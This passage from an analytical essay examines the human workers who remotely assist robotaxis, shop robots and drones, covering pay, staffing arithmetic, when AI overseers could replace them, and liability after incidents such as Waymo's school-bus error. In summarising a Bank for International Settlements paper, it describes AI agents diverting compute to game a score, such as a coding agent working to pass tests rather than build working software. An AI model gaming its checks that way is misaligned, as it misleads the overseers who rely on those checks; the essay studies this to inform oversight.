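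This is remote driving, with one person per machine, so wages matter much more than in remote assistance, and employers are already looking abroad for workers. Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, trains 100 robot arms using remote operators, ten in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. In May 2026 a worker in Mexico cleaned a home in the United States by remotely operating a humanoid robot from Gatsby, a San Francisco service. University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a reposted news item, describes similar work near Shenzhen, done with headsets and motion-tracking gear.

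Encord also plans a centre in Hayward, California, where hundreds of operators would take control when a deployed robot gets something wrong. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen says that once they have learned where the robots fail, the company can move the work abroad or to the Midwest. Jobs at the centre may therefore be temporary, even if the robots go on needing help for years.

Much less is public about the people who help pavement delivery robots. The Los Angeles Times has reported on a man who lost his job to the robots and then got a new one because of them. Shift patterns, entry requirements and pay remain unclear.

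### Pay compared

"None found" means that the sources used for this table state no pay, not that no figure exists anywhere.

| Job | Country and year | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-robot operator, Telexistence | Japan, 2022 | 1,450 yen ($11.41) an hour; up to 1,800 yen ($14.16) at night | SoraNews24 |
| Night technical support engineer, Telexistence | Japan, 2022 | 2,000 yen ($15.73) an hour | SoraNews24 |
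| Shop-robot operator, Astro Robotics | Philippines, 2025 | $250–315 a month | Slashdot |
| Commercial drone pilot | United States, 2026 | $50,000–68,000 a year | AIN |
| Drone flight operations manager | United States, 2026 | up to six figures a year | AIN |
| Drone flight coordinator | United States | none found | |
| Robotaxi assistant | United States, Philippines, China | none found | |
| Truck assistance specialist | United States | none found | |
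| Pavement-robot operator | United States | none found | |
| Humanoid-robot operator | United States, Mexico, Philippines, China | none found | |

The drone figures are one training director's estimates for related jobs. The Manila figure comes from a single news report, and the Tokyo figures come from an advertisement, so what Telexistence ended up paying may differ. An employer setting pay for a robotaxi assistant in the United States would do better to start from local wages for dispatchers or call-centre staff than from any figure in the table.

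### Waymo's two tiers

Unlike Telexistence, which moved a whole job abroad, Waymo divides its assistants' work by difficulty. About half of the assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, where they handle the simpler requests. They work for outside vendors under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and they learn American road rules. The other half work in Arizona and Michigan and include the whole Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police.

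Besides wages, the time difference is a reason for this arrangement. 6 p.m. in Phoenix is 9 a.m. the next day in Manila, so Philippine staff can cover American evenings and nights in their own daytime. Having centres in several places also protects the company if one loses power.

But it limits promotion. A good assistant in the Philippines may become a team leader for the vendor but would have to move to another country to join the senior tier, the Event Response Team. At Pony.ai, by contrast, three of the assistants in Wong's article have become team leaders and another trains new hires.

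American staff may face the same problem, but more slowly. If routine work in the United States shrinks, because it goes abroad or because the cars need less help, fewer Americans will gain the experience that the senior team requires. Waymo would then have to recruit from outside or train people for emergencies who haven't spent years handling ordinary requests.

Routine requests are easier to hand over to software, so the Philippine jobs look the most exposed, though their low cost may protect them for a while. If the vendors pay what Astro pays, which is only a guess, half of the minimum of 294 full-time staff that Waymo needs would earn a total of about half a million dollars a year. At 400,000 rides a week, that is two to three cents per ride. Waymo would save little by automating the work, though it might do so anyway to get faster answers.

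Waymo also has a political reason to replace its remote workers with software. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Markey called the use of foreign remote workers "completely unacceptable" at a Senate hearing in early 2026. If political pressure forced Waymo to bring the jobs home, each would cost far more, so replacing it with software would save more.

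### How many people do this work

Any estimate of the number of supervision jobs has to start from fleets. Waymo needs at least 294 full-time assistants to keep 70 on duty every hour of the week. Pony.ai would need 280 to 420 for the same coverage of its 2,000 vehicles, with one assistant on duty for every 20 to 30. Adding Astro's 60 brings the total at the three employers to roughly 630 to 770 people.

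Goldman Sachs estimates, which Wong cites, give a similar order of magnitude. The bank counted about 7,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025 and puts the current ratio at six vehicles per remote operations worker, which implies about 1,200 jobs. Trucks, drones and pavement robots would add to this, but their operators publish too little to say by how much. The worldwide total is probably in the low thousands, but this estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, or by more if it included people like Flores who produce training data. China alone has more than 40 state-owned centres for that work.

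Goldman expects about six million robotaxis in 2035 and 26 vehicles per staff member, which would mean about 230,000 jobs. At ten vehicles per employee, roughly Waymo's present level, the same fleet would need 600,000 employees. If Goldman's 26 refers to people on duty rather than people employed, round-the-clock cover would raise its 230,000 to about 970,000. All three estimates depend on the fleet growing more than 800-fold in ten years.

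Shop robots offer fewer jobs. Japan has 56,000 convenience stores, according to NVIDIA, whose chips the Telexistence robots use. If every store had a robot, there would be about 11,000 jobs at Astro's current ratio of one worker per five stores, most of them probably outside Japan.

Growth in drone supervision jobs is harder to judge. McDanolds thinks the American drone industry could grow from tens of thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands within two to three years of Part 108 taking effect. His institute sells training for those jobs, and his forecast covers everyone in the industry. He also expects that one coordinator will be able to oversee tens or even hundreds of aircraft. If so, coordinators will be a small part of the total.

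### Can supervision absorb displaced workers?

In *From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?*, Malliaros and Pacheco-Jaramillo (2026) propose a "Supervisory Society" in which people displaced by automation specialise in overseeing AI. They suggest that moving workers into these roles is more realistic than retraining schemes that always lag behind the technology. To test the idea, they compared unemployment, exposure to AI and the share of managers in the workforce across 12 countries from 2014 to 2023.

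The paper's results do not support it. In its preferred model, a larger share of managers had no significant effect on unemployment and did not significantly change the effect of AI exposure. The paper concludes that adding managers is not enough to cushion job losses.

The test was weak. These data count restaurant managers as supervisors, but almost certainly not Waymo assistants. The index of AI exposure combines fixed scores for occupations with each country's mix of industries, so it can change when workers move between industries but not when a company starts using AI. Of the four peer reviewers, one approved the paper, one approved it with reservations and two did not approve it. The idea could still be right, because it also covers jobs such as auditing algorithms, which don't involve fleets of vehicles.

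Some people have moved from driving jobs to supervising self-driving vehicles. Sun Jian was a driving instructor in Hebei before he joined Pony.ai, first as a safety operator in the car and later as a remote assistant, and Aurora has retrained some of its drivers. But Waymo has about 17 cars in motion for each remote assistant on duty. If people would otherwise have driven those cars, remote assistance creates about one hour of work for every 17 hours of driving lost.

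Robotaxis also create work for mechanics, cleaners and electricians, and Waymo claims to be creating thousands of such jobs. These jobs may well matter more to displaced drivers than supervision jobs do. With half of Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines, drivers in American cities lose about 34 hours of work for each hour of remote assistance done in the United States.

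## Which supervisory tasks are automated first

How many people keep these jobs depends on which supervisory tasks software takes over, and in what order. In robot fleets, software already does most of the work of noticing and sorting problems. People and software both diagnose problems and decide what to do, but people are still responsible for the result.

### The five tasks in today's fleets

Noticing problems was the first supervisory task to be automated. Remote assistance is designed so that the car detects when it needs help, and the car detects collisions too. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, an alert should reach a remote worker about a tenth of a second after a crash, and the car pulls over whether or not the worker confirms the crash. But incidents in freeway construction zones suggest that early automation of a task doesn't ensure it is done well.

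Software also does most of the sorting of requests. Waymo's system matches requests to workers by their certificates, and Tesla's software assigns cars to operators, who cannot choose their own. These systems sort by type and availability, but a person still has to work out which car to free first in a jam of robotaxis.

Diagnosis is harder to divide up. Waymo's software settles most of its own requests before a worker answers, but its cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed. Some of the requests the software settles were therefore never problems. They may still cost money if a worker had already opened the video when the car moved on. Workers answer the remaining requests, such as the question about the school bus in Austin.

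In some systems, such as those at Motional and May Mobility, the car proposes its own plan. The worker's role in the decision has shrunk to approving or rejecting that plan before the software runs its final safety check, though a worker who rejects it can still suggest a better one.

Software keeps the records for the last task, answering for the result. Aurora's system starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool and links the session to their user ID. May Mobility records its staff's screens. People still do much of the judging. Tesla's team leads audit a sample of requests and take an operator off duty for coaching if they find a gap in the operator's knowledge.

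The company bears the consequences. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. A company spokesperson said the restriction was temporary, according to *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026).

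### Logged interventions as training data

Each answer from a remote worker can also help to make the next one unnecessary. Motional writes that plans its staff have reviewed, combined with data from the car, can become training data for the whole fleet. Companies publish few details, but training of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. The car stops and stores its sensor data along with the plan it proposed.
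2. A worker approves the plan or draws another, and the log links that answer to the situation.
3. Engineers collect many such pairs and adjust the driving software until its own plans come close to the good answers.
4. They test the new version on recorded and simulated cases, then release it to every car.

These cases are more useful for training than ordinary miles because they come from situations the software could not resolve. A redrawn path is more informative than an approval because it shows a better path. Wrong answers do harm, however. If the worker's "No" about the Austin school bus went into the training data unreviewed, it would train cars to drive past school buses. Someone has to check the answers first, which is also supervisory work.

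The log also contains only situations in which a car sent a request. If a car enters a closed lane without sending one, there is no human answer to learn from, and engineers have to find the case through complaints, police reports and crash data. Training on interventions therefore helps most with problems that the software already detects.

Only Motional gives figures on how the mix of requests has changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. It does not say how much of that improvement came from logged interventions.

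The fall in the share of interactions about obstacles doesn't show how far total interactions fell. If other interactions stayed equally frequent per mile, the total dropped by 89%. For every 100 interactions before (90 about obstacles and ten about other things), there would be fewer than 11 afterward. But if the total stayed the same, other interactions must have become nine times as common. The first scenario is more plausible, but Motional has not published the total.

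### A better machine or an automated supervisor

Engineers could use the same log to improve the car's driving software, so that the car changes lanes twice to get around a blocked pick-up lane without sending a request. They could also use it to build a program in the operations centre that receives the car's request and approves the plan in place of a worker. Both save the worker's time, but only the second is an AI overseer, because in the first case nothing other than the driving software checks the plan.

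The seven companies' letters to Markey describe improvements to the cars, but none describes a program that answers requests in a worker's place. The fall in Waymo's requests per mile is therefore evidence that driving software is improving, but it is very little evidence about whether AI can supervise.

A separate overseer would be most useful if it had something the car lacks, such as a larger computer, reports from nearby cars or the city's list of road closures. If it had only the car's camera view and had learned from the same logs, it might well make the same mistakes as the car.

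A company can also lower the request rate by letting its vehicles proceed without confirmation, even if they drive no better. For example, Waymo would have received fewer requests during the San Francisco power cut if it had let its cars pass dark traffic signals without confirmation. Judging a fleet by its request rate therefore also requires counting the crashes, traffic violations and blockages that happened with no request beforehand. If that number rises per mile while requests fall, the company may just have loosened its rules for when a vehicle can proceed without a request.

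### How many supervisors a fleet needs

A better car and an automated supervisor both reduce employment through the same identity:

supervisors needed = miles × requests per mile × minutes per request / minutes worked per supervisor

The miles and the minutes worked must cover the same period. An automated supervisor reduces the number of requests that reach a person, so only the requests that still reach a person count for staffing.

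Suppose a fleet drives 24,000 miles an hour, about as much as Waymo's did in February 2026, and sends one request every ten miles. If each request takes half a minute, the fleet generates 1,200 minutes of work an hour. It needs about 29 supervisors if each spends 42 minutes an hour on requests, which is the 70% rule of thumb. If the miles then quadruple and the requests per mile fall to a fifth, the work falls to 960 minutes an hour (4 × 1/5 = 0.8 of the original). The fleet then needs about 23 supervisors, or 20% fewer.

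This assumes that the average request takes as long as before, but it will probably take longer because the easy requests are automated first. If the average rises from 30 seconds to 37.5, the fleet needs as many supervisors as it did before automation. At 45 seconds, it needs 20% more.

Employment depends just as much on fleet growth. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide, after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. If miles double every year, requests per mile have to halve every year for employment to stay flat. Goldman Sachs forecasts six million robotaxis by 2035, which would mean the fleet nearly doubling every year for a decade. The number of supervisors could therefore rise for years even as software takes over more of each supervisor's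 work.

Miles can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half the miles they drive. If better dispatch halved those empty miles, Waymo would drive about a quarter fewer miles for the same number of rides. It would also need about a quarter fewer supervisors, if empty cars send as many requests per mile as full ones. Passenger calls and cleanliness checks depend on rides rather than miles, so a staffing plan should count them separately. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026.

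The identity gives an average, but a company also has to staff for peaks. Tesla uses the San Francisco power cut to argue that its American staff are more reliable (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). But moving the same number of people to the United States would not have shortened Waymo's queue.

### The case that supervision goes early

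Remote assistance looks easy to automate. The work happens on screens, employers log the requests and the answers, and Waymo already scores its workers on correctness and speed. Such logs and scores would give a developer most of what is needed to train a replacement.

The fleet evidence fits this argument for routine requests. Static obstacles were most of the work at Motional in 2022 and are now a small part of it. But that work declined because the cars improved, so the evidence shows that routine requests are eliminated early, not that an AI overseer replaces supervisors.

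The argument is weaker for rare cases, because there are few recordings of them. At the rate assumed earlier for Waymo's fleet, one emergency every two and a half weeks, there would be only about 21 recordings a year, no two quite alike. A log of path suggestions also contains nothing about how to talk to police officers or frightened passengers.

### The case that checking goes last

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the most developed case for the opposite view, arguing that as machines make work cheap, the human capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

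Their model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls quickly as both grow. The cost for a person to verify the result is:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long an error takes to show, from milliseconds for a mistake that stops a program from compiling to years for a bad venture capital investment. The model includes this whole period in the cost of checking, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost, because an expert can often tell early how something will end. Computing power is not in the formula. Better monitoring tools and more practice can also lower the cost, but only slowly.

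A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage. It pays for a check only when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on one check. These two limits divide tasks into four zones. The examples do not come from the paper.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: checking whether a car is clean | Runaway Risk Zone: matching a year of invoices to payments |
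| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: pulling a stuck car out of a ditch | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether a fleet is ready for a new country |

The danger lies in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm profits from using a machine it cannot afford to check. Catalini and colleagues describe two ways this zone could grow.

They call one of them the Missing Junior Loop. People become good checkers by first doing routine work, and automation removes that work. In the model, experience settles at the total of routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. Suppose routine work provides 80% of a person's practice and simulation 20%. If automation removes three quarters of the routine work, experience eventually falls by 60% and the cost to verify rises to 2.5 times its earlier level. Waymo's senior team, which depends on experienced assistants, runs the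 same risk.

The other is the Codifier's Curse: experts who correct a machine help to automate their own work, because their corrections become data that makes the next machine cheaper to build. An expert who refuses gains little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge. Motional's use of reviewed plans is a clear example, except that its staff do not appear to have a choice, since the company logs their answers.

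Given its cost formulas, the paper proves that the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100% as computing power grows, while the share that people can afford to verify depends on their experience. It also proves that experience declines if routine work shrinks and nothing replaces it, and that larger budgets, more simulation or better monitoring would help. But it assumes the wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power, and it also assumes that people do less routine work as machines do more. The paper adds the Codifier's Curse as a remark outside its formal core.

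The main result also depends a lot on how the paper models the two costs. It assumes that automation gets cheaper as computing power grows and that human checking does not, so a gap between them has to open. Catalini and colleagues also consider using AI to check AI, at a cost that falls in the same way, which would in theory close the gap. But they argue that the checker and the worker would share blind spots, and they represent this with a penalty that they assume is much greater than one but do not estimate. Whether people remain the last checkers depends heavily on the size of that penalty, which would have to be measured in experiments.

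The model's definition of checking is also a problem. A check counts as human judgement only until somebody can measure it, after which it counts as ordinary machine work, as with an automated software test. If every check that software takes over stops counting as a check, the claim that checking is automated last becomes very hard to disprove.

Remote assistance does not fit the claim well in any case. Its feedback time is usually seconds or minutes, because the car either gets past the obstacle or it doesn't. By the paper's formula, most requests are easy to verify and should therefore be automated early. The formula describes the invoice-matching agent much better, since that agent's errors may stay hidden until an audit. Robotaxi companies also don't treat remote assistance as a scarce skill. Waymo has about half of it done in the Philippines, where wages are low.

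### Routine answers first, responsibility last

The remaining possibility is that the job splits. The economist Luis Garicano described how this could work in a model of a firm published in 2000. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who know the rarer ones and pass any they cannot solve up another level. This saves money because only a few people have to learn the unusual cases.

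A robotaxi company is organized much like this, with the car at the bottom, ordinary assistants above it and an emergency team at the top. The number of specialists in Garicano's model follows the same arithmetic as the employment identity. If each worker meets one problem an hour and refers 10% of these problems to a specialist, who spends six minutes on each, one specialist can support 100 workers. If the workers learn enough to refer only 5%, one specialist can support 200.

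The model also helps explain why Waymo's cars request help even when they could proceed without it. Workers in the model learn less and pass more problems to their superiors when help is cheap, and Waymo's help is both cheap and quick, taking only seconds. If Waymo had to move its Philippine jobs to the United States, help would become more expensive, and the company would have a reason to make its cars send fewer requests whether or not the software had improved.

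Two of the model's assumptions fail for cars. The first is that each worker has to learn a skill individually. A company can copy one improvement to thousands of cars, so it is worth training the bottom layer much further than Garicano's workers would train themselves. The second is that workers can tell when a problem is beyond them. The cars in the construction zones apparently could not, and the layers above can't help with a problem that isn't passed up to them.

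What happens to the people in the middle depends on which of their tasks are automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that seemed likely to disappear once computers arrived. Software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, because fewer people could do the remaining work. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175% after software took over the difficult parts of their work, such as tracking stock and calculating prices.

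Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measure an occupation's expertise by how specialised the words in its task descriptions are. When expertise rose by one standard deviation (a statistical measure of a typical difference), wages rose by 18%. This is a correlation, and the data end before today's AI systems, so it can suggest whether pay will rise or fall, but not by how much.

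Automation could make the remote assistant's job either more or less expert. Motional's cars now handle most static obstacles themselves, and if mainly unusual driving situations remain, the job will become more expert, like that of the accounting clerks. At Pony.ai, passengers' calls have taken up more of the day as the cars have improved. If that continues, the job will move towards ordinary customer service, which more people can do. Both changes could happen at Waymo because it has two tiers.

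Autor and Thompson's framework also leaves out a training problem that Catalini and colleagues emphasise. Higher pay for the remaining experts attracts applicants, but it doesn't replace the years of routine requests through which earlier experts learned the work. A company that automates simple requests and keeps a senior team will have to pay for practice that used to be a by-product of ordinary work.

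Of the three views, the split fits the fleet evidence best, because routine requests have declined and Waymo keeps its hardest cases with people. But so far the routine work has mostly shifted to the car, not to an AI supervisor in the middle of the hierarchy. The autonomous vehicle researcher Philip Koopman expects people to have a role in how the vehicles behave, and therefore in safety, for the foreseeable future, according to The News' *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. He does not say how many people will be needed.

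Responsibility could stay with people long after routine answers are automated and still provide very few jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checkers to be concentrated where failures are expensive for the company, and where the law or an insurer makes somebody pay for them. Waymo's Event Response Team is part of the American half of its remote staff, so it probably has no more than about 35 people on duty at a time for the whole fleet.

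## When replacing a human supervisor pays and when the law forbids it

Whether a company should keep a person on a supervisory task depends mostly on the cost of each decision and of each mistake. An AI overseer usually makes decisions more cheaply. It may also make more mistakes, but replacing the person still pays if the extra mistakes cost less than the wages saved. In some cases, the law requires a person even when an AI would save money.

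### The break-even rule

The expected cost of a decision is the price of the answer plus the error rate times the average loss per error. An AI overseer pays when

AI cost + AI error rate × loss per error < person's cost + person's error rate × loss per error

which is the same as

AI error rate − person's error rate < (person's cost − AI cost) / loss per error

The right-hand side is the allowance, or how much more often the AI overseer can be wrong before it becomes more expensive than a person. Suppose a decision takes a person 30 seconds, an AI overseer makes it for one cent, and the American wage is $18 an hour. The lower wage is close to the top of the range reported for Astro Robotics' staff in Manila.

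| Hourly wage | Person's cost per decision | Saving per decision | Loss per error | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | 15 cents | 14 cents | $10,000 | 14 errors per million decisions |
| $18 | 15 cents | 14 cents | $5 | 2.8 percentage points |
| $1.85 | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | $5 | about 0.1 percentage points |

A $10,000 error might be a low-speed collision, and a $5 error might be sending a clean car back to the depot. To be cheaper than a person who is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the AI overseer in the first case can make at most 1,014 errors per million decisions, compared with the person's 1,000. It has to be practically as good as the person, and showing that would take a very large number of test cases. In the second case it could be wrong 29 times as often as the person, and in the third only about twice as often.

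Giving the $5 decisions to software and keeping people for the $10,000 ones works only if something can tell them apart beforehand. If one in 1,000 of the decisions sorted as $5 really has $10,000 at stake, the average loss per error rises from $5 to about $15, and the allowance at $18 an hour falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. A company that automates its routine requests therefore needs to know how often it sorts them wrongly, as well as how often the software answers them wrongly.

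By the same arithmetic, adding an AI overseer alongside a person is easy to justify when mistakes are expensive, and much easier than removing the person. A second check that costs one cent pays for itself on $10,000 decisions if it prevents one error per million. False alarms take up more of the person's time, but if 1% of decisions raised one and each took another 30 seconds, this would add only 0.15 cents per decision.

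### Idle time, surges and delay

The table counts only the 30 seconds a person spends on each decision, but companies pay for whole shifts. In the earlier pool example, 70 people answer 3,000 requests an hour and are busy 36% of the time. At $18 an hour each, they cost $1,260 an hour, or 42 cents per request. If an AI overseer replaced the whole pool, the company would save 41 cents per request, and the allowances in the first two cases would nearly triple. If the AI answered half the requests but all 70 people stayed on shift, the company would save nothing.

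Night shifts are an extreme case of this. Someone who answers ten requests an hour at 4 a.m. costs $1.80 per request, before any night premium. The night shift looks like the best one to automate, unless the company needs that person there in case of a collision. Waymo already reduces the cost of night shifts by assigning them to its staff in the Philippines.

Surges strengthen the case further. The earlier example needed 55 extra people to handle a fivefold surge. At $18 an hour, they would cost about $8.7 million a year, mostly for time spent waiting. A company with enough computing capacity can instead run more copies of an AI overseer when it needs them.

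But in a surge, many cars usually need help with the same problem, and copies of one program will tend to give the same answer. If the program misjudges dark traffic signals, it could send a wrong answer to every car in the city within minutes. A room of 125 people would make mistakes too, but probably not all the same one. The break-even rule uses averages, so it doesn't capture this risk. A company that could not survive one very bad day should put a higher loss into the formula.

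Faster answers can be worth more than the wages saved. If we again make an assumption, that a robotaxi in service earns $20 an hour, an answer that arrives 29 seconds sooner adds 16 cents' worth of working time, ten times what the Manila worker costs per decision. Counting that time raises the allowance in the third case from about 0.1 points to 3.3. The benefit is smaller if no riders are waiting, or if the car would have solved the problem itself before anyone replied.

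### The cost of building an overseer

These figures leave out the cost of developing the AI overseer, which is about the same for 100 vehicles as for 10,000. Suppose building, testing and maintaining one costs $5 million a year. At a saving of 14 cents per decision, the company needs about 36 million decisions a year to recover that. If each vehicle sends one request an hour around the clock, the company needs about 4,100 vehicles. If the human supervisors are paid Manila wages, the saving per decision is smaller and the company needs about 105,000 vehicles, roughly 13 times the number of commercial robotaxis worldwide.

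Better driving software reduces the savings from replacing human supervisors. If requests per vehicle fall to a fifth, the fleet needed to break even at American wages grows from 4,100 vehicles to about 20,000. The savings also shrink when each supervisor can support more vehicles. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock costs about $11 million a year at $18 an hour, and if each could support twice as many vehicles, an AI overseer could save at most half that. The companies with the best cars therefore have the least to gain from automating the supervisor, unless they want faster answers or protection against surges.

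An outside supplier could spread the development cost over several fleets. But this would create a new kind of correlated failure, in which one faulty overseer gives bad advice to competing companies' cars on the same day.

### When workers stop checking

Many companies will probably have software propose an answer and a person check it, rather than replace the person at once. If the check takes 20 seconds at $18 an hour, the decision costs 11 cents instead of 15. The saving is real only if the person actually checks the answer, which depends partly on them.

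Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much of a task to give to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance that a delegated task turns out right is

AI's success rate + (1 − AI's success rate) × share of errors caught × worker's own success rate

In the paper's main example, the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and a worker alone gets 75%. A worker supervising the system gets 78% right if they catch half of its errors, but only 65% if they check nothing. They have to catch about 38% of the errors to do as well as they would alone.

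Whether the worker checks the result depends on what they have at stake. In the example, the difference between a right and a wrong result is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Handing over the task unchecked lowers the success rate by ten points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2 units, the worker still gains 0.6 overall. The employer loses 2.6 units and gets back only 0.6, because it counts 30% of the worker's saved effort as its own gain. A rational worker who is bad enough at finding errors will therefore skip the check, leaving the employer 2 units worse off.

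A better AI system can make the results worse. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, so that a worker now loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking. Someone whose effort is worth 1 unit, and who is too bad at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, used to do the task by hand and now delegates it. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though they are no lazier or more gullible than before.

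In the model, a tiny change in ability can abruptly switch a worker between doing everything by hand, delegating and checking, and delegating without checking. This is because the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either none or all. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises faster as people delegate more, some workers do best by delegating only part of their tasks, and the switch becomes more gradual. The prediction that some workers will rationally stop checking is therefore more robust than the prediction that they will stop suddenly.

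The paper also shows how an employer could estimate the model's inputs, using records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI help. The clinician working alone matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 17 cases, and the AI system alone did so in 14. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI system's errors. But the difference between 17 and 15 cases could easily be chance, and the paper uses the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the theory.

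In the model, more workers check an AI overseer's answers when the employer pays for the checking itself, provided that the employer can observe it. Fewer check when they face a deadline or a heavy workload, or when they believe the AI system is more accurate than it is. If Waymo scored these workers on speed, as it does its remote workers, time spent checking would count against them.

### Whether firms buy enough checking

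Employers also decide how much checking to pay for. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that competition does not always make them buy too little.

In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for useful work and divert the rest to raising a score that the firm does not care about. For example, a coding agent might work on passing the tests rather than on building the software the firm needs. The more capacity all agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a loss will destroy part of every firm's output. No single firm can noticeably change that risk, so each takes it as given.

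Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make the score less attractive to the agent. This reduces diversion in their own firm. But when all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, which gives every agent slightly more reason to divert. Owners ignore this effect when they set their budgets, so if there were no common risk, people would be better off with slightly less verification than owners buy.

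With common risk, more verification also makes the shared loss less likely, and the total effect can go either way. The result is clearer if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. They then get about the same useful output from fewer machines, diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall, and people are better off.

This is theory, and the wage effect depends on a fixed supply of labour. To gauge the magnitudes roughly, Pinter asked four large language models for plausible inputs. Their central answers implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are guesses by AI systems, not measurements. Still, the result about moving money suggests that it makes sense for any company buying more agents to ask whether some of that budget would be better spent on checking the ones it has.

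In the model, the common loss falls on other firms and their workers. The model does not cover cases where one company's car injures a pedestrian, and in those cases the amount of checking depends much more directly on liability.

### Liability and the school-bus case

The break-even rule includes only the loss that the company itself pays. If a $10,000 error costs the company $2,000 and somebody else bears the rest, the allowance at $18 an hour rises from 14 errors per million to 70. Stricter liability therefore makes inaccurate overseers, human or software, more expensive for the company.

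Replacing a human supervisor with software may also change what an injured party has to prove. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If software gave the wrong answer, the injured party would more likely have to show that the company was careless in using it or that the product was defective, which could take expert evidence about how the software works. In either case, if an outside vendor is involved, its contract with the company may determine who finally pays.

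The Austin school-bus case shows that a quick decision can carry a large risk. A Waymo car acted on a remote worker's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Nobody was hurt, but if one such error in 1,000 led to a loss of $10 million, the average loss per error would be $10,000, the amount in the first row of the table. A company that sorted its requests by how long they take to answer would have misclassified this one.

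*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the case to question the whole industry's use of remote staff. Based on the seven companies' replies, it concludes that no federal standards govern this work and that policymakers need to ensure that remote assistance meets clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

One of the report's three possible explanations for the school-bus error is that the worker had no US driving licence, but this was probably not the cause. Although Waymo does not require its overseas staff to have a US licence, the NTSB says this worker was in Michigan. Bringing the Philippine jobs to the United States would therefore not have prevented the error.

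The worker more plausibly misread the picture or had a poor camera view than received an outdated picture over a slow connection. Waymo's usual delay is a fraction of a second, and a bus usually keeps its stop arms out for many seconds, so the connection would have to have been far worse than normal.

The last is whether the car will follow bad advice. According to Senator Markey's office, every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous suggestions. Zoox came close to promising this, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." Waymo was more careful, writing on February 17 that its driving system "can also reject" suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", which does not rule out accepting a wrong one. The NTSB published its account two weeks later, so Waymo was not responding to it.

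The companies' answers about delay show little agreement on a standard. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox one of 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it knows of no such threshold for remote assistance, and there may not be a single one. A car that has stopped at a blocked street to request help can wait another half-second without harm, so for most requests the accuracy of the answer matters more than its speed.

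California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its freeway order of November 11, 2026, after Waymo cars entered an active construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides for the second time in a year. Neither reported reason for the order concerns remote staff, whom the article mentions only as background.

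To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its vehicles can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Hiring more remote assistants might not be enough, because the regulator wants the car itself to detect the hazards. Anyone staffing a fleet in California should also check the current text and status of Senate Bill 1246 before settling on a plan.

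### Drones under the proposed Part 108

American drone rules are closer to naming the supervisor's job in law. The FAA's proposed Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), would require a company with an operating certificate to fill two positions, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, security and training, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

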